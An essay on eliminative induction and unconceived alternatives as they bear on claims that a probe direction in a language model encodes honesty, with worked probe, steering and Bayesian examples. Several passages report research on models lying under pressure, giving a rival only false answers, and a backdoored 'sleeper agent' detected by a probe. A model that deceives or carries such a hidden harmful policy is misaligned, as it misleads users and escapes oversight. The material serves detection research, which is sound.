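# Eliminative induction and unconceived alternatives in interpreting neural network directions

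## What it means to say that a direction encodes honesty

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. Much of the work on large language models concerns directions, which are patterns in a model's internal numbers that rise and fall with some property of the text, such as its sentiment. Honesty is one of the properties researchers most want to find, because a reliable internal sign of dishonesty would help people catch a model that misleads them. Researchers have found directions that separate honest from dishonest outputs, and some say such a direction encodes honesty.

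Researchers usually argue by elimination that a direction encodes honesty. They think of other things the direction might track, run tests that should rule those out, and keep honesty as the remaining explanation. Philosophers of science call this eliminative induction. Its familiar weakness is that the right explanation may be an unconceived alternative, one that nobody has thought of yet. How serious this weakness is depends on which of several things "encodes honesty" is taken to mean.

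### A worked example in two dimensions

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, the activation. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain the subject with a toy model whose activations contain only two, and the same device works here with invented values. Suppose a researcher records the activation at the last token of six answers:

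- honest: (2, 1), (4, 2), (3, 3)
- dishonest: (1, −3), (0, −2), (−1, −1)

The honest activations average (3, 2) and the dishonest ones average (0, −2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the mean difference, (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one that points the same way. The researcher projects each activation onto this direction by adding 0.6 times its first number to 0.8 times its second. The honest answers score 2.0, 4.0 and 4.2, and the dishonest ones score −1.8, −1.6 and −1.4. Adding a cut-off at 0.9, halfway between the two average scores, completes a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers.

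Logistic regression, another way to fit a probe, adjusts the weights to make the prediction error on the labelled examples small, and it usually arrives at a somewhat different direction. In this example, the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups is about (0.71, 0.71). Direction (1, 0), which uses only the first number, also sorts all six answers correctly. The six answers provide no evidence for which of these directions the model uses.

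We can tell them apart with new data. Suppose three new honest answers have activations (5, 0), (1, 2) and (3, −1), and three dishonest ones have (1, −2), (4, −1) and (0, 0). On the mean-difference direction, the honest answers score 3.0, 2.2 and 1.0, and the dishonest ones score −1.0, 1.6 and 0. The standard summary is the AUROC, the share of honest–dishonest pairs in which the honest answer scores higher, with ties counting half. Only one of the nine pairs here is in the wrong order (1.0 against 1.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Scoring by the first number alone gives an AUROC of 0.72.

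An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 means the scores rank the answers almost perfectly in reverse, so the direction still separates true answers from false ones. Flipping the direction's sign turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) reports truth probes that averaged 0.006 on trials where a model gave a rival only false answers, though it almost always told an ally the truth. Jayabahu describes this as a result about what can be decoded, which leaves open what the model believes or uses.

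Researchers can also use the same direction to change what the model does. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing each activation *h* with *h* + α*u*, where *u* is the direction. Adding five times (0.6, 0.8) to the average dishonest activation, (0, −2), moves it to the honest average, (3, 2), and the researcher then checks whether the output changes to match. Erasure removes from the activations the information that lets a linear probe recover the label. In its simplest form, it subtracts from each activation its score times the direction, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*. This moves both the honest and dishonest averages to (0.96, −0.72). Along the one remaining dimension, the six original answers give an AUROC of 4/9, close to chance.

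Mean differences and probes are both in regular use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe mean differences as a dependable way to shift a model's refusals, helpfulness or style with little computation and no retraining. They describe probes as a tool for monitoring and for auditing what information a model contains. They also warn that a direction found on one task or model may not work on another, and that steering may disturb several features at once.

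### Truth, belief, honesty and deception

The labels in the example were given, but in practice somebody has to decide what makes an answer honest. A statement is true if it matches the facts, whereas a speaker is honest if they say what they believe, even if it is false. Deception also involves trying to make someone else believe something false.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of language models around the gap between truth and honesty. Take the question of whether a certain shop opens on Sundays, and suppose that it does:

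| Model's belief | Model's statement | Is the belief accurate? | Is the statement true? | Is the model honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | yes | yes | yes |
| closed | closed | no | no | yes |
| open | closed | yes | no | no |
| closed | open | no | yes | no |

A probe that detected true statements would get two of these four answers wrong if used to detect honesty. It would flag the sincere mistake as dishonest and pass the intended falsehood that happened to be true. Whether that second answer is a lie depends on the definition. Ren and colleagues count any statement that departs from the speaker's belief, if the speaker intends the hearer to accept it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) set out the typical definition in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, which also requires the statement to be false. They add that one can deceive without lying, by leaving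 something out or by a feint in sport, and that jokes, fiction, role play and error all produce falsehoods that are not lies.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Ren and colleagues avoided this dispute by adopting a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. They compared that answer with what the same model states under pressure to lie. They wrote the scenarios so that a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody, but did not measure intent. Across 27 models, all available by early 2025, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

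Researchers can easily train a probe on one of these properties and name it after another. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics and recorded a model's activations as it processed them. They made many of the false sentences by swapping entries in a reference table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They then trained a classifier (a small neural network, not a linear probe) to predict whether a sentence was true. Its accuracy on topics it had not seen in training averaged between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. The labels marked only whether each sentence was true, and none of the sentences was a lie, but the title refers to lying and the text to the model's "internal belief". Using those terms requires assuming that the model believes the true sentences and disbelieves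 the false ones, and that the classifier would respond in the same way when the model asserts something it disbelieves.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to doubt the second half of that inference. It compares linear truth probes with the answers of two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. If a model encodes the right answer but outputs the wrong one, the probe should assign high probability to the right answer while the model assigns high probability to the wrong one. That pattern was common on only one of the three sets. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model had low confidence. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the proportions may well be different in newer models, but a mismatch between probe and output is still not enough on its own to show that a model lied.

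Labels that come from instructions raise a similar problem. Researchers often train a probe on activations produced under two contrasting instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in such probes' performance. They interpret the pairs as capturing deceptive intent. That may be right, but the label shows only which instruction the model received.

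### Four claims of rising strength

With the vocabulary in place, it is possible to say more exactly what someone might claim about a direction:

1. **Separation.** The direction separates the labelled examples that researchers fitted it on.
2. **Generalization.** It also separates honest from dishonest outputs in new data.
3. **Use.** The model draws on what the direction carries when it produces its output.
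4. **Content.** What the direction carries is honesty, and not something that merely goes along with honesty in the data.

In the toy example the first six answers establish separation, and the next six give modest support to generalization. Use would need a steering or erasure experiment with the output in view. Even a successful one would leave content open. Suppose that every dishonest answer so far, old and new, came from a prompt that asked the model to play a character. Then a direction for role play would separate the training examples and the new ones, and steering along it might well change what the model says. Role play would be a confound, a property that varies with honesty in the data and could explain the probe's success. (The order is one of ambition and not of strict logic. Steering can move the output along a direction that sorts new answers poorly.)

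A detector only needs to generalize. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input and then follows a hidden harmful policy. Researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, took the mean difference between the activations for "yes" and for "no", and used this direction to score other inputs. It detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter does not require knowledge of the mechanism as long as the information is there.

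Even people who only want a dishonesty detector need to ask what the direction encodes. The detector has to generalize to the cases it will meet in use, and some of those will be kinds of dishonesty for which nobody has labelled examples. Past AUROCs offer little direct guidance about such cases, so much of the reason to trust the detector has to come from a view about what the direction encodes.

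Writers differ on which of the four claims the word "encodes" asserts. Barez and colleagues list "P is encoded" among the conclusions that probing can properly support, and "the model uses P" among those it cannot. In this weak sense, to encode a property is to contain information about it, and generalization is enough. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the standard philosophical examples: smoke carries information about fire, and mumps carry information about measles. But anything that correlates with honesty carries information about it, so the role-play direction would also encode honesty in this sense.

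People who announce an honesty direction are usually making the content claim, that honesty is what the direction carries. The rest of the argument concerns this claim, called the honesty hypothesis. A rival hypothesis is any other account of what the direction carries that also predicts the results so far.

### What philosophers ask of a representation

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that represents something, from its content, which is what that state represents. Williams and colleagues note that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. A direction is a candidate vehicle, but finding one does not establish its content. Several philosophers have proposed standards for what else researchers should show to establish it.

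In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding begins with an ambiguity in the word "representation". Machine learning researchers often use it for any intermediate activation. The sense that matters for explanation is stronger, because it supports claims such as "if the system had not represented this property, it would have failed at the task". Harding proposes three criteria for this stronger sense.

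Her first criterion is that the activations must carry information about the property. A successful probe is enough to show this. If honest and dishonest labels are equally common, someone who has not seen the activation has one bit of uncertainty about the label. A probe's cross-entropy loss is a penalty that grows as the probe assigns less probability to the right label, and its expected value is an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. An expected loss of 0.3 bits therefore means that the activation carries at least 0.7 bits of information about the label.

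It is harder to establish that the model uses the information. The experimenter has to reduce the information about the property, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and find that the output gets worse in the expected way. In an example Harding credits to an anonymous referee, a model continuing the phrase "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an intervention removes only the information about singular and plural, the model should end up split between "is" and "are". If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has changed something about tense.

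Strictly, the requirement to leave everything else unchanged covers every other property the activation carries information about. Harding accepts that in practice researchers will choose a finite list of properties to control for, and that some properties worth controlling for may be "alien", with no obvious match among human concepts. She also allows that when two properties are too closely correlated to manipulate separately, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

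Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, requires that the activation can get the property wrong. Information in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense leaves no room for such errors, because a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. An honesty direction would misrepresent honesty if an answer contradicted the model's belief while its activation scored as honest and the later layers treated it as honest. Harding's test is to correct the activation and see whether performance improves as expected. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

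Herrmann and Levinstein set standards for belief in particular, and treat all of them as matters of degree:

- **Accuracy:** what a probe decodes should mostly be true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs should respect logic and survive rephrasing, so that confidence in a sentence goes with doubt about its negation.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding should work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
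- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation as one relies on a belief.

Their case against relying on accuracy alone is partly empirical. When they added negated sentences to the kind of data that Azaria and Mitchell had used, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Negated sentences are easy to add once someone notices that they are missing. The deeper problem, they argue, is that the data must consist of settled, uncontroversial facts, and on such facts truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Testing for coherence does not solve this, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true". Testing how the model uses its beliefs is also difficult, because true beliefs would help a deceiver as much as a truthful speaker. The expected effect of altering a belief on the output therefore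 depends on what else the model is doing.

These are standards for belief, but honesty is a relation between a belief and a statement, so an honesty direction has to meet further requirements. To be accurate, it would have to match labels for whether the model's statements agree with its beliefs, and those labels can't be obtained from a list of true and false sentences. Coherence would require, among other things, that when the model confidently believes a claim, the direction does not score both asserting and denying it as honest. Uniformity would have to hold across ways of being dishonest as well as across subjects.

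Researchers try to meet these demands with three kinds of test. In a generalization test, they keep the direction fixed and use it to score data that differ from the fitting data in topic, wording or source. In an erasure test, they remove the linear information about a label, then check what a probe can still recover or which abilities the model has lost. In a causal test, they change activations along the direction, for instance by steering, and compare the change in output with what the honesty hypothesis predicts.

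## Confirming a hypothesis by eliminating its rivals

These tests support the honesty hypothesis by eliminating other hypotheses, not by detecting honesty directly. If a direction still separates honest from dishonest answers after the topic changes, the researcher learns mainly that it does not track topic. If it also separates them after the wording changes, it probably does not track wording. The strength of the support therefore depends on which other hypotheses there are.

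### An argument that needs a complete list

Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, calls this kind of reasoning "inference to the only explanation" and, following the philosopher Alexander Bird, writes out its premises. For an honesty direction they would be:

1. Something explains the results so far.
2. The only possible explanations are that the direction carries honesty, that it carries role play, that it carries topic, and so on to the end of some list.
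3. The evidence rules out everything on the list except honesty.
4. Therefore the direction carries honesty.

The conclusion follows because premise 2 contains the word "only". Without that word, a researcher could rule out every rival on the list and the direction could still carry something the list left out.

Experiments on the model provide evidence about premise 3. Premise 2 is harder to support. McCoy (2021) argues in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning* that defenders of the method have never properly justified this premise. They tend to call their list of hypotheses plausible or uncontroversial, which may be a good reason to work with the list but does not make it likely to contain the truth.

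Adding a catch-all makes any list of hypotheses complete. "The direction carries honesty, or it carries something else" covers every case, but no experiment could rule out "something else". The philosopher John Norton recommends a list broad enough to make us very confident that it includes the right answer. McCoy replies that a list can also be too broad, because we can't conclude anything from the evidence if the list admits every logical possibility. To be useful, a list must include the right answer and be short enough to work through, and the researcher needs some reason to think it meets both conditions.

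### From Bacon to Bayes

Francis Bacon argued in 1620 that positive cases alone are a poor guide to which feature accounts for a property, because any collection of things has several features in common. *Beyond Experience* gives the example of a rug, a chair and a tea bag, which may all be imported, flammable and the same colour. Bacon thought that only God, the angels and perhaps other higher intelligences could pick out the right feature from positive cases alone. People also need cases where the property is absent, so that they can rule features out.

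John Stuart Mill turned this idea into rules in 1843. His method of difference compares a case where something happens with a case where it doesn't. If the two cases match in every circumstance but one, that circumstance is the cause or part of it. Researchers use a similar method when they fit a direction on paired prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for deception. But a prompt that asks for deception may also ask for an unusual answer or an invented character. The comparison isolates honesty only if the researcher has noticed and removed these other differences.

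Philosophers took up elimination again in the 1990s, often with Einstein as their example. In Norton's reconstruction, which McCoy summarizes, Einstein began with a family of possible equations for gravity and eliminated candidates until one remained. He required, among other things, conservation of energy and momentum and agreement with Newton's theory in the appropriate limit. John Earman noted in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that for decades few physicists searched for alternatives to general relativity, and that when physicists did, they found a "zoo" of them. He concluded that the earlier physicists had not been justified in giving Einstein's theory a high probability. He wanted the search for possibilities to count as part of the method, alongside the experiments that eliminate them.

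Philip Kitcher defended eliminative induction in 1993 as an alternative to Bayesian reasoning, which updates the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. James Hawthorne argued in the same year that the two are much the same, writing that "the very essence of Bayesian induction is the refutation of false competitors". On this view, evidence can eliminate a false rival without contradicting it, as long as the rival makes the evidence much less probable than a competitor does. This suits probes well, because a rival hypothesis such as role play seldom makes a probe result impossible.

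### The argument in probabilities

Write *h* for the prior probability of the honesty hypothesis, meaning its probability before the tests. (This *h* has nothing to do with the activation *h* in the steering formula.) Each listed rival has a prior of its own, r_1, r_2 and so on. One more hypothesis completes the list: the catch-all, which is the claim that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Its prior is *c*, and all the priors add up to 1. Finally, each hypothesis has a likelihood L, the probability of the evidence E if that hypothesis is true. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability of the honesty hypothesis after the tests:

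P(honesty | E) = hL_h / (hL_h + r_1L_1 + r_2L_2 + … + cL_c)

A researcher might give the honesty hypothesis a prior of 0.3 and give 0.1 to each of four rivals: role play, obedience to an instruction to deceive, uncertainty about the answer, and negative tone. That leaves 0.3 for the catch-all. If her tests eliminate all four rivals, their likelihoods are zero and their terms drop out.

If the catch-all predicts the results as well as the honesty hypothesis does, L_c equals L_h and the likelihoods cancel. The posterior probability of the honesty hypothesis is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.5. If L_c is only a tenth of L_h, the probability is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.03), or about 0.91. The experiments and the eliminated rivals are the same in both cases. The probabilities differ only because hypotheses that nobody has written down predict the results less well in the second case.

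In the first case, eliminating the four rivals freed 0.4 of probability. Half of it went to the catch-all for unlisted hypotheses, so the catch-all and the honesty hypothesis each rose from 0.3 to 0.5. Eliminating a listed rival never changes the ratio between these two probabilities. The ratio changes only if the evidence is more likely under the honesty hypothesis than under the catch-all, or the reverse.

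The same point holds for the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. "False" here includes the catch-all. Completely eliminating four rivals gives a Bayes factor of only about 2.3 when L_c equals L_h, and about 23 when L_c is a tenth of L_h.

The prior of the catch-all matters too. The table below keeps the honesty hypothesis and the four rivals in the same proportions as before, eliminates all four, and varies *c*:

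| Prior of the catch-all | L_c equal to L_h | L_c half of L_h | L_c a tenth of L_h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

These figures flatter the tests, because real ones rarely bring a rival's likelihood down to zero. Suppose the results have a probability of 0.8 on the honesty hypothesis and 0.04 on each of the four rivals, with priors as in the original example. The two answers fall from 0.50 to 0.48 and from 0.91 to 0.86. Imperfect elimination costs something, but the uncertainty about the catch-all is much larger. (The calculation treats the whole battery as one body of evidence. Multiplying results together as if each test were independent would be a further mistake.)

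### Why the catch-all has no definite likelihood

A researcher can often estimate the likelihood of a listed rival. If the direction tracks negative tone, it should do badly on cheerful lies, and she can say roughly how badly. She can't make such a prediction from the catch-all. *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints a 1962 discussion in which the statistician George Barnard raised this problem with Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian. Savage had proposed completing any list of hypotheses with "something else". Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and said that we do not know it. Savage agreed that such a likelihood would be "particularly vague", though he thought "something else" would usually be very improbable to begin with.

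Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, explains where the vagueness comes from. The catch-all is equivalent to a long "or" statement that joins every hypothesis nobody takes seriously and every hypothesis nobody has thought of. Its likelihood is therefore the average of their likelihoods, each weighted by that hypothesis's share of the catch-all's prior. Some of these hypotheses would predict the evidence perfectly, but nobody can check how much of the weight they have. In the example, L_c would be a tenth of L_h if a tenth of the weight belonged to hypotheses that fit as well as honesty and the rest to hypotheses that the results refute. Salmon thought that estimating this likelihood amounts to guessing the future history of science.

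We can set a lower bound on the posterior without guessing how probable the results are on the unconceived alternatives, because that probability cannot exceed 1. If the results have a probability of 0.8 on the honesty hypothesis and all four rivals have been eliminated, the posterior of the honesty hypothesis is at least 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.3), or about 0.44. Someone who accepts every prior in the example can therefore conclude only that the probability lies between 0.44 and 1.

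The prior *c* is also uncertain. Savage expected it to be tiny, but the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony argued for a fairly high value. Salmon reports Shimony's reasoning that science is difficult, and that the successful theory has often been one nobody had conceived when scientists were choosing among the others. Kyle Stanford later built a full historical argument on this pattern. Salmon's example is nineteenth-century optics, when physicists were comparing the wave and particle theories of light. Neither theory could explain the dark lines that appear in the spectrum of sunlight after it passes through certain gases. Salmon writes that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking strong at that point, since explaining the lines required a new physics of atoms.

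McCoy thinks the search for rivals can give us evidence about *c*. If people hunt thoroughly for Easter eggs in a garden and find none, there are probably few left. Similarly, failing to find alternative theories after a hard search should be evidence that few exist. He recognizes that the searchers may not have looked hard enough. So a short list of rival interpretations of an honesty direction is little evidence that few others exist until we know who looked for more and how.

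### Doing without a number for the catch-all

If the catch-all's likelihood can't be estimated, Salmon recommends comparing the listed hypotheses in pairs instead of calculating the probability of a single one. The ratio of two posteriors equals the ratio of the priors times the ratio of the likelihoods, and the catch-all cancels out. The honesty hypothesis starts at 0.3 and role play at 0.1, so the odds are 3 to 1. If the results are ten times as probable under honesty as under role play, the odds become 30 to 1.

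But odds of 30 to 1 between two hypotheses are compatible with both being almost certainly false. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who believes that a dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella in a kitchen that takes precautions and a 20% chance in one that does not. She tests five dishes and all five are positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for the careful kitchen and 0.00032 for the careless one, so the evidence favours the careless kitchen by more than three million to one. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives the three hypotheses equal priors, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen.

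The inspector had a warning that her list of hypotheses might be incomplete, because her results were very improbable on both of them. A researcher whose direction has passed every test gets no such warning, because her results are what the honesty hypothesis led her to expect. They would look the same if an unlisted hypothesis predicted them equally well.

Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian in the 1962 discussion, was untroubled by this. He said that a posterior probability is conditional on the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and that a new hypothesis can be added when somebody thinks of it. Barnard objected that probabilities which depend on different lists are not comparable. His objection also applies to interpretability. Suppose one team considers two rivals and reports a probability of 0.9 that its direction carries honesty, while another team considers ten and also reports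 0.9. The second team had to find evidence against many more rivals to reach the same figure. In the worked example, the probability of honesty given that the truth is on the list becomes exactly 1 once the four rivals are eliminated, however much probability the researcher has set aside for the catch-all.

Wenmackers and Romeijn try to keep the catch-all in view without pretending to know its probabilities. They describe two ways of doing so:

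- In the "silent" version, the researcher makes every probability conditional on the current list, as Lindley suggested, and says nothing about the rest.
- In the "vocal" version, she writes symbols for the catch-all's prior and likelihood and leaves them without numerical values.

They recommend using the silent version for ordinary work and switching to the vocal one when somebody proposes a new hypothesis. The researcher then "shaves off" the new hypothesis from the catch-all, gives it a prior as if she had thought of it at the start, and works out how well it predicts the evidence she already has. The ratios among the old hypotheses' probabilities don't change.

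Definite numbers make this easier to see, though Wenmackers and Romeijn would leave some of them unspecified. The researcher arrived at 0.91 by assuming that the catch-all predicted her results a tenth as well as honesty did. A colleague now proposes a fifth rival that predicts them just as well as honesty. The researcher gives it 0.1 of the 0.3 she had reserved for the catch-all, and keeps her old assumption for the remaining 0.2. The probability of honesty is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.02), or about 0.71. It fell from 0.91 without any new experiment, because her guess about the catch-all was wrong.

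*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that a reasoner who adds hypotheses after the fact under Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules loses the usual Bayesian guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates. It also offers a modified version of the rules that keeps a form of the guarantee. The problem might arise because someone can always invent a hypothesis that fits all the past data perfectly and, when it fails on the next result, invent another. A cautious researcher might therefore give a late hypothesis less credit for fitting results that were already known when it was proposed. That seems right for a rival that somebody tailored to the data, but too harsh for an obvious confound that everyone overlooked.

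### Two kinds of underdetermination

Eliminating a hypothesis requires knowing that it has failed a test. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that this is often unclear, because a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions. When a prediction fails, the evidence does not settle whether to give up the hypothesis or one of the other assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this problem holist underdetermination. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, proposed that there was another planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

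Suppose a probe direction separates honest from dishonest answers about geography but reaches an AUROC of only 0.55 on answers about medicine. The hypothesis that the direction represents honesty may be false, or the labels may be wrong. The researcher assumed that the model had learned the correct medical facts, and if it hadn't, some of the answers labeled dishonest were sincere mistakes. She may also have recorded the activation at the wrong token.

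*Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004) restates Duhem's problem as a question of how much a bad result should lower confidence in each assumption. In an invented example, the honesty hypothesis has a prior of 0.5, and the claim that the labels are right has an independent prior of 0.8. The probability of a poor result is 0.05 if both are true, 0.6 if the hypothesis is true but the labels are wrong, and 0.5 if the hypothesis is false. After a poor result, the probability of the honesty hypothesis falls to 0.24, and the probability that the labels are right falls to 0.67. If the researcher's prior for the labels had been 0.95, the probability of the honesty hypothesis would have fallen to 0.13. Careful checks on the labels therefore make a failed test more informative about the direction.

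Duhem's point also makes rival hypotheses hard to refute. Suppose a researcher wants to rule out the hypothesis that her direction tracks answer length. She matches honest and dishonest answers for length in words, and the direction still separates them. If the model represents length in tokens, the two groups may still differ in token length, and the length hypothesis could still be true. This is one reason to give "eliminated" rivals a small likelihood instead of zero.

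Contrastive underdetermination is a different problem, in which nothing has failed but several hypotheses fit the same evidence. Suppose that in every dataset so far, the dishonest answers were also ones the model would have been unlikely to give without special prompting. A direction that tracks how unusual an answer is for that model would then sort all of them correctly, and so would a direction that tracks honesty. Even with perfect labels and flawless tests, this evidence would not show which of the two a direction tracks.

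New kinds of data can break such a tie. Smeenk (2026), in *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning*, draws this lesson from tests of general relativity since the 1960s. Tests in one setting, such as the solar system, often can't distinguish theories that differ elsewhere, so physicists use evidence from other settings, such as gravitational waves. They can combine the results because each candidate theory makes predictions for all of those settings. Smeenk adds that elimination is fragile where theories provide few such links between settings. This seems to be true of an honesty direction, since "this direction carries honesty" gives only a rough expectation of how a lie on a trivia question should compare with a misleading report about code, while general relativity gives exact predictions for both planets and colliding black holes.

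Some philosophers have concluded from contrastive underdetermination that evidence hardly constrains belief. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replies that they have conflated separate claims. It is easy to show that indefinitely many incompatible theories logically entail any finite body of evidence. But this does not show that a given theory always has an equally well-supported rival, let alone that all its rivals are equally well supported. Laudan thinks the argument relies on treating whatever is logically possible as reasonable to believe.

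The formula allows this reply, because two hypotheses that predict the evidence equally well keep their prior odds, which need not be even. For example, a direction might carry honesty in every dataset that anyone has tested and the number of commas everywhere else. This hypothesis fits all the results, but its prior is minute because no one has a reason to expect a model to work like that. Tulodziecki makes a similar point about conspiracy theories in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*: with enough effort, their advocates can make them fit the observations, but that alone does not make them serious rivals. The unusual-answer hypothesis is more plausible. Language models are built to predict text, so a direction that tracks how predictable an answer is would not be surprising, and a researcher who gave this rival a negligible prior would need to explain why.

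Laudan's reply therefore works best against rivals that somebody has already stated. We can set the comma hypothesis aside because we can see how contrived it is, but we cannot inspect the unstated hypotheses in the catch-all, and some of them may be as natural as the honesty hypothesis.

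## The problem of unconceived alternatives and its critics

Some philosophers have looked to the history of science for evidence about how much probability the catch-all deserves. The best-known argument of this kind is Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, which he outlined in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) and developed in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argues that past scientists repeatedly accepted a theory without having thought of a serious rival that fitted their evidence just as well, and that present scientists are probably in the same position.

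### The argument, premise by premise

1. Scientists accept many of their fundamental theories by elimination, which is reliable only if they have considered all the serious alternatives.
2. Past scientists who reasoned this way repeatedly failed to conceive of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence at least as well as the theory they accepted.
3. Present scientists are no better at conceiving of alternatives.
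4. Therefore many present theories probably have serious alternatives that nobody has thought of, and elimination does not justify believing those theories.

Stanford applies the first premise only to uses of elimination in fields where we have good reason to doubt that we can list all the plausible possibilities, as Ruhmkorff explains in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2011). These fields mostly study things that are far removed from human perception because they are too small, slow or distant.

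The second premise needs a standard for what counts as a serious alternative. Stanford counts an alternative as serious if later scientists accepted it. This excludes far-fetched hypotheses, but it also lets him find missed alternatives only to theories that scientists have since replaced.

The third premise extends the argument from past theories to present ones. Stanford suggests that the failure to conceive of alternatives may be a general feature of human thinking. If so, better instruments would not fix it. He still recommends using present theories, but without believing everything they imply about the hidden parts of nature.

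### What Darwin missed

Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin published a hypothesis called pangenesis, which Novick and Scholl describe in *Presume It Not*. Darwin proposed that each cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate and multiply by dividing. They collect in the reproductive cells and pass to the offspring, where they lie dormant until they direct its growth.

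The hypothesis explained a good deal. It held that children resemble their parents because they grow from their parents' gemmules, that a trait can skip generations if its gemmules stay dormant, and that an animal can regrow a limb because gemmules gather at the wound. It also explained how children could inherit characteristics their parents had acquired during life, which Darwin believed they did.

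On this account, features of the parent's body cause the matching features in the child through gemmules. Darwin did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same hereditary material. In that case, a mother's red hair and her son's both result from something passed down the family line, and hers does not cause his. Modern genetics is a theory of this "common-cause" type. Stanford's *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* presents common-cause inheritance as the crucial alternative that Darwin missed. Novick and Scholl agree that it could have explained the facts as well as pangenesis did. They add that Darwin failed to recognize it as a serious contender even when Francis Galton proposed a theory of that type. Darwin was privately confident in pangenesis, and wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that if it was stillborn,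 "it will, thank God, at some future time reappear".

Stanford finds similar gaps in the two theories that came next, Galton's and August Weismann's. Weismann believed that the hereditary material must break up as an organism develops, so that different cells end up with different parts. He didn't conceive of a process that would leave a complete copy in every cell.

Novick and Scholl think pangenesis is a poor example of a scientific community going wrong, because most of Darwin's contemporaries did not accept it. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it brought together more facts than any earlier attempt, but complained that "all its elements are inferences". The Italian botanist Federico Delpino objected that nobody had shown that gemmules exist or can do what Darwin required of them. The episode supports Stanford's claim that an able scientist can fail to imagine alternatives. It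 gives less support to the claim that scientists in general believe theories because they have overlooked the alternatives, since Lewes and Delpino responded much as Stanford would have advised.

### Older versions of the worry

The worry goes back at least to Mill, who wrote that two hypotheses may explain the same phenomena while "probably a thousand more" are beyond our power to conceive. Lawrence Sklar gave the problem its modern form in 1975 and 1981. He called underdetermination "transient" when the evidence available now does not favour one theory over another, although later evidence might. Stanford added that the problem is also recurrent. He argues that whenever scientists have to decide whether to believe a theory, there is probably some new rival they have missed. He criticized Sklar for assuming without argument that there are vast numbers of respectable hypotheses nobody has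 thought of, and turned to history to provide an argument.

In his entry on underdetermination in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kyle Stanford distinguishes these rivals from the ones that philosophers invent. Anyone can produce a rival to a theory by proposing that the theory is false but everything observable happens as if it were true, or that powerful beings manipulate our experience to make the theory look true. Stanford regards such rivals as versions of Descartes's evil deceiver. They cast as much doubt on the existence of tables as on that of atoms, so they raise no special problem for science.

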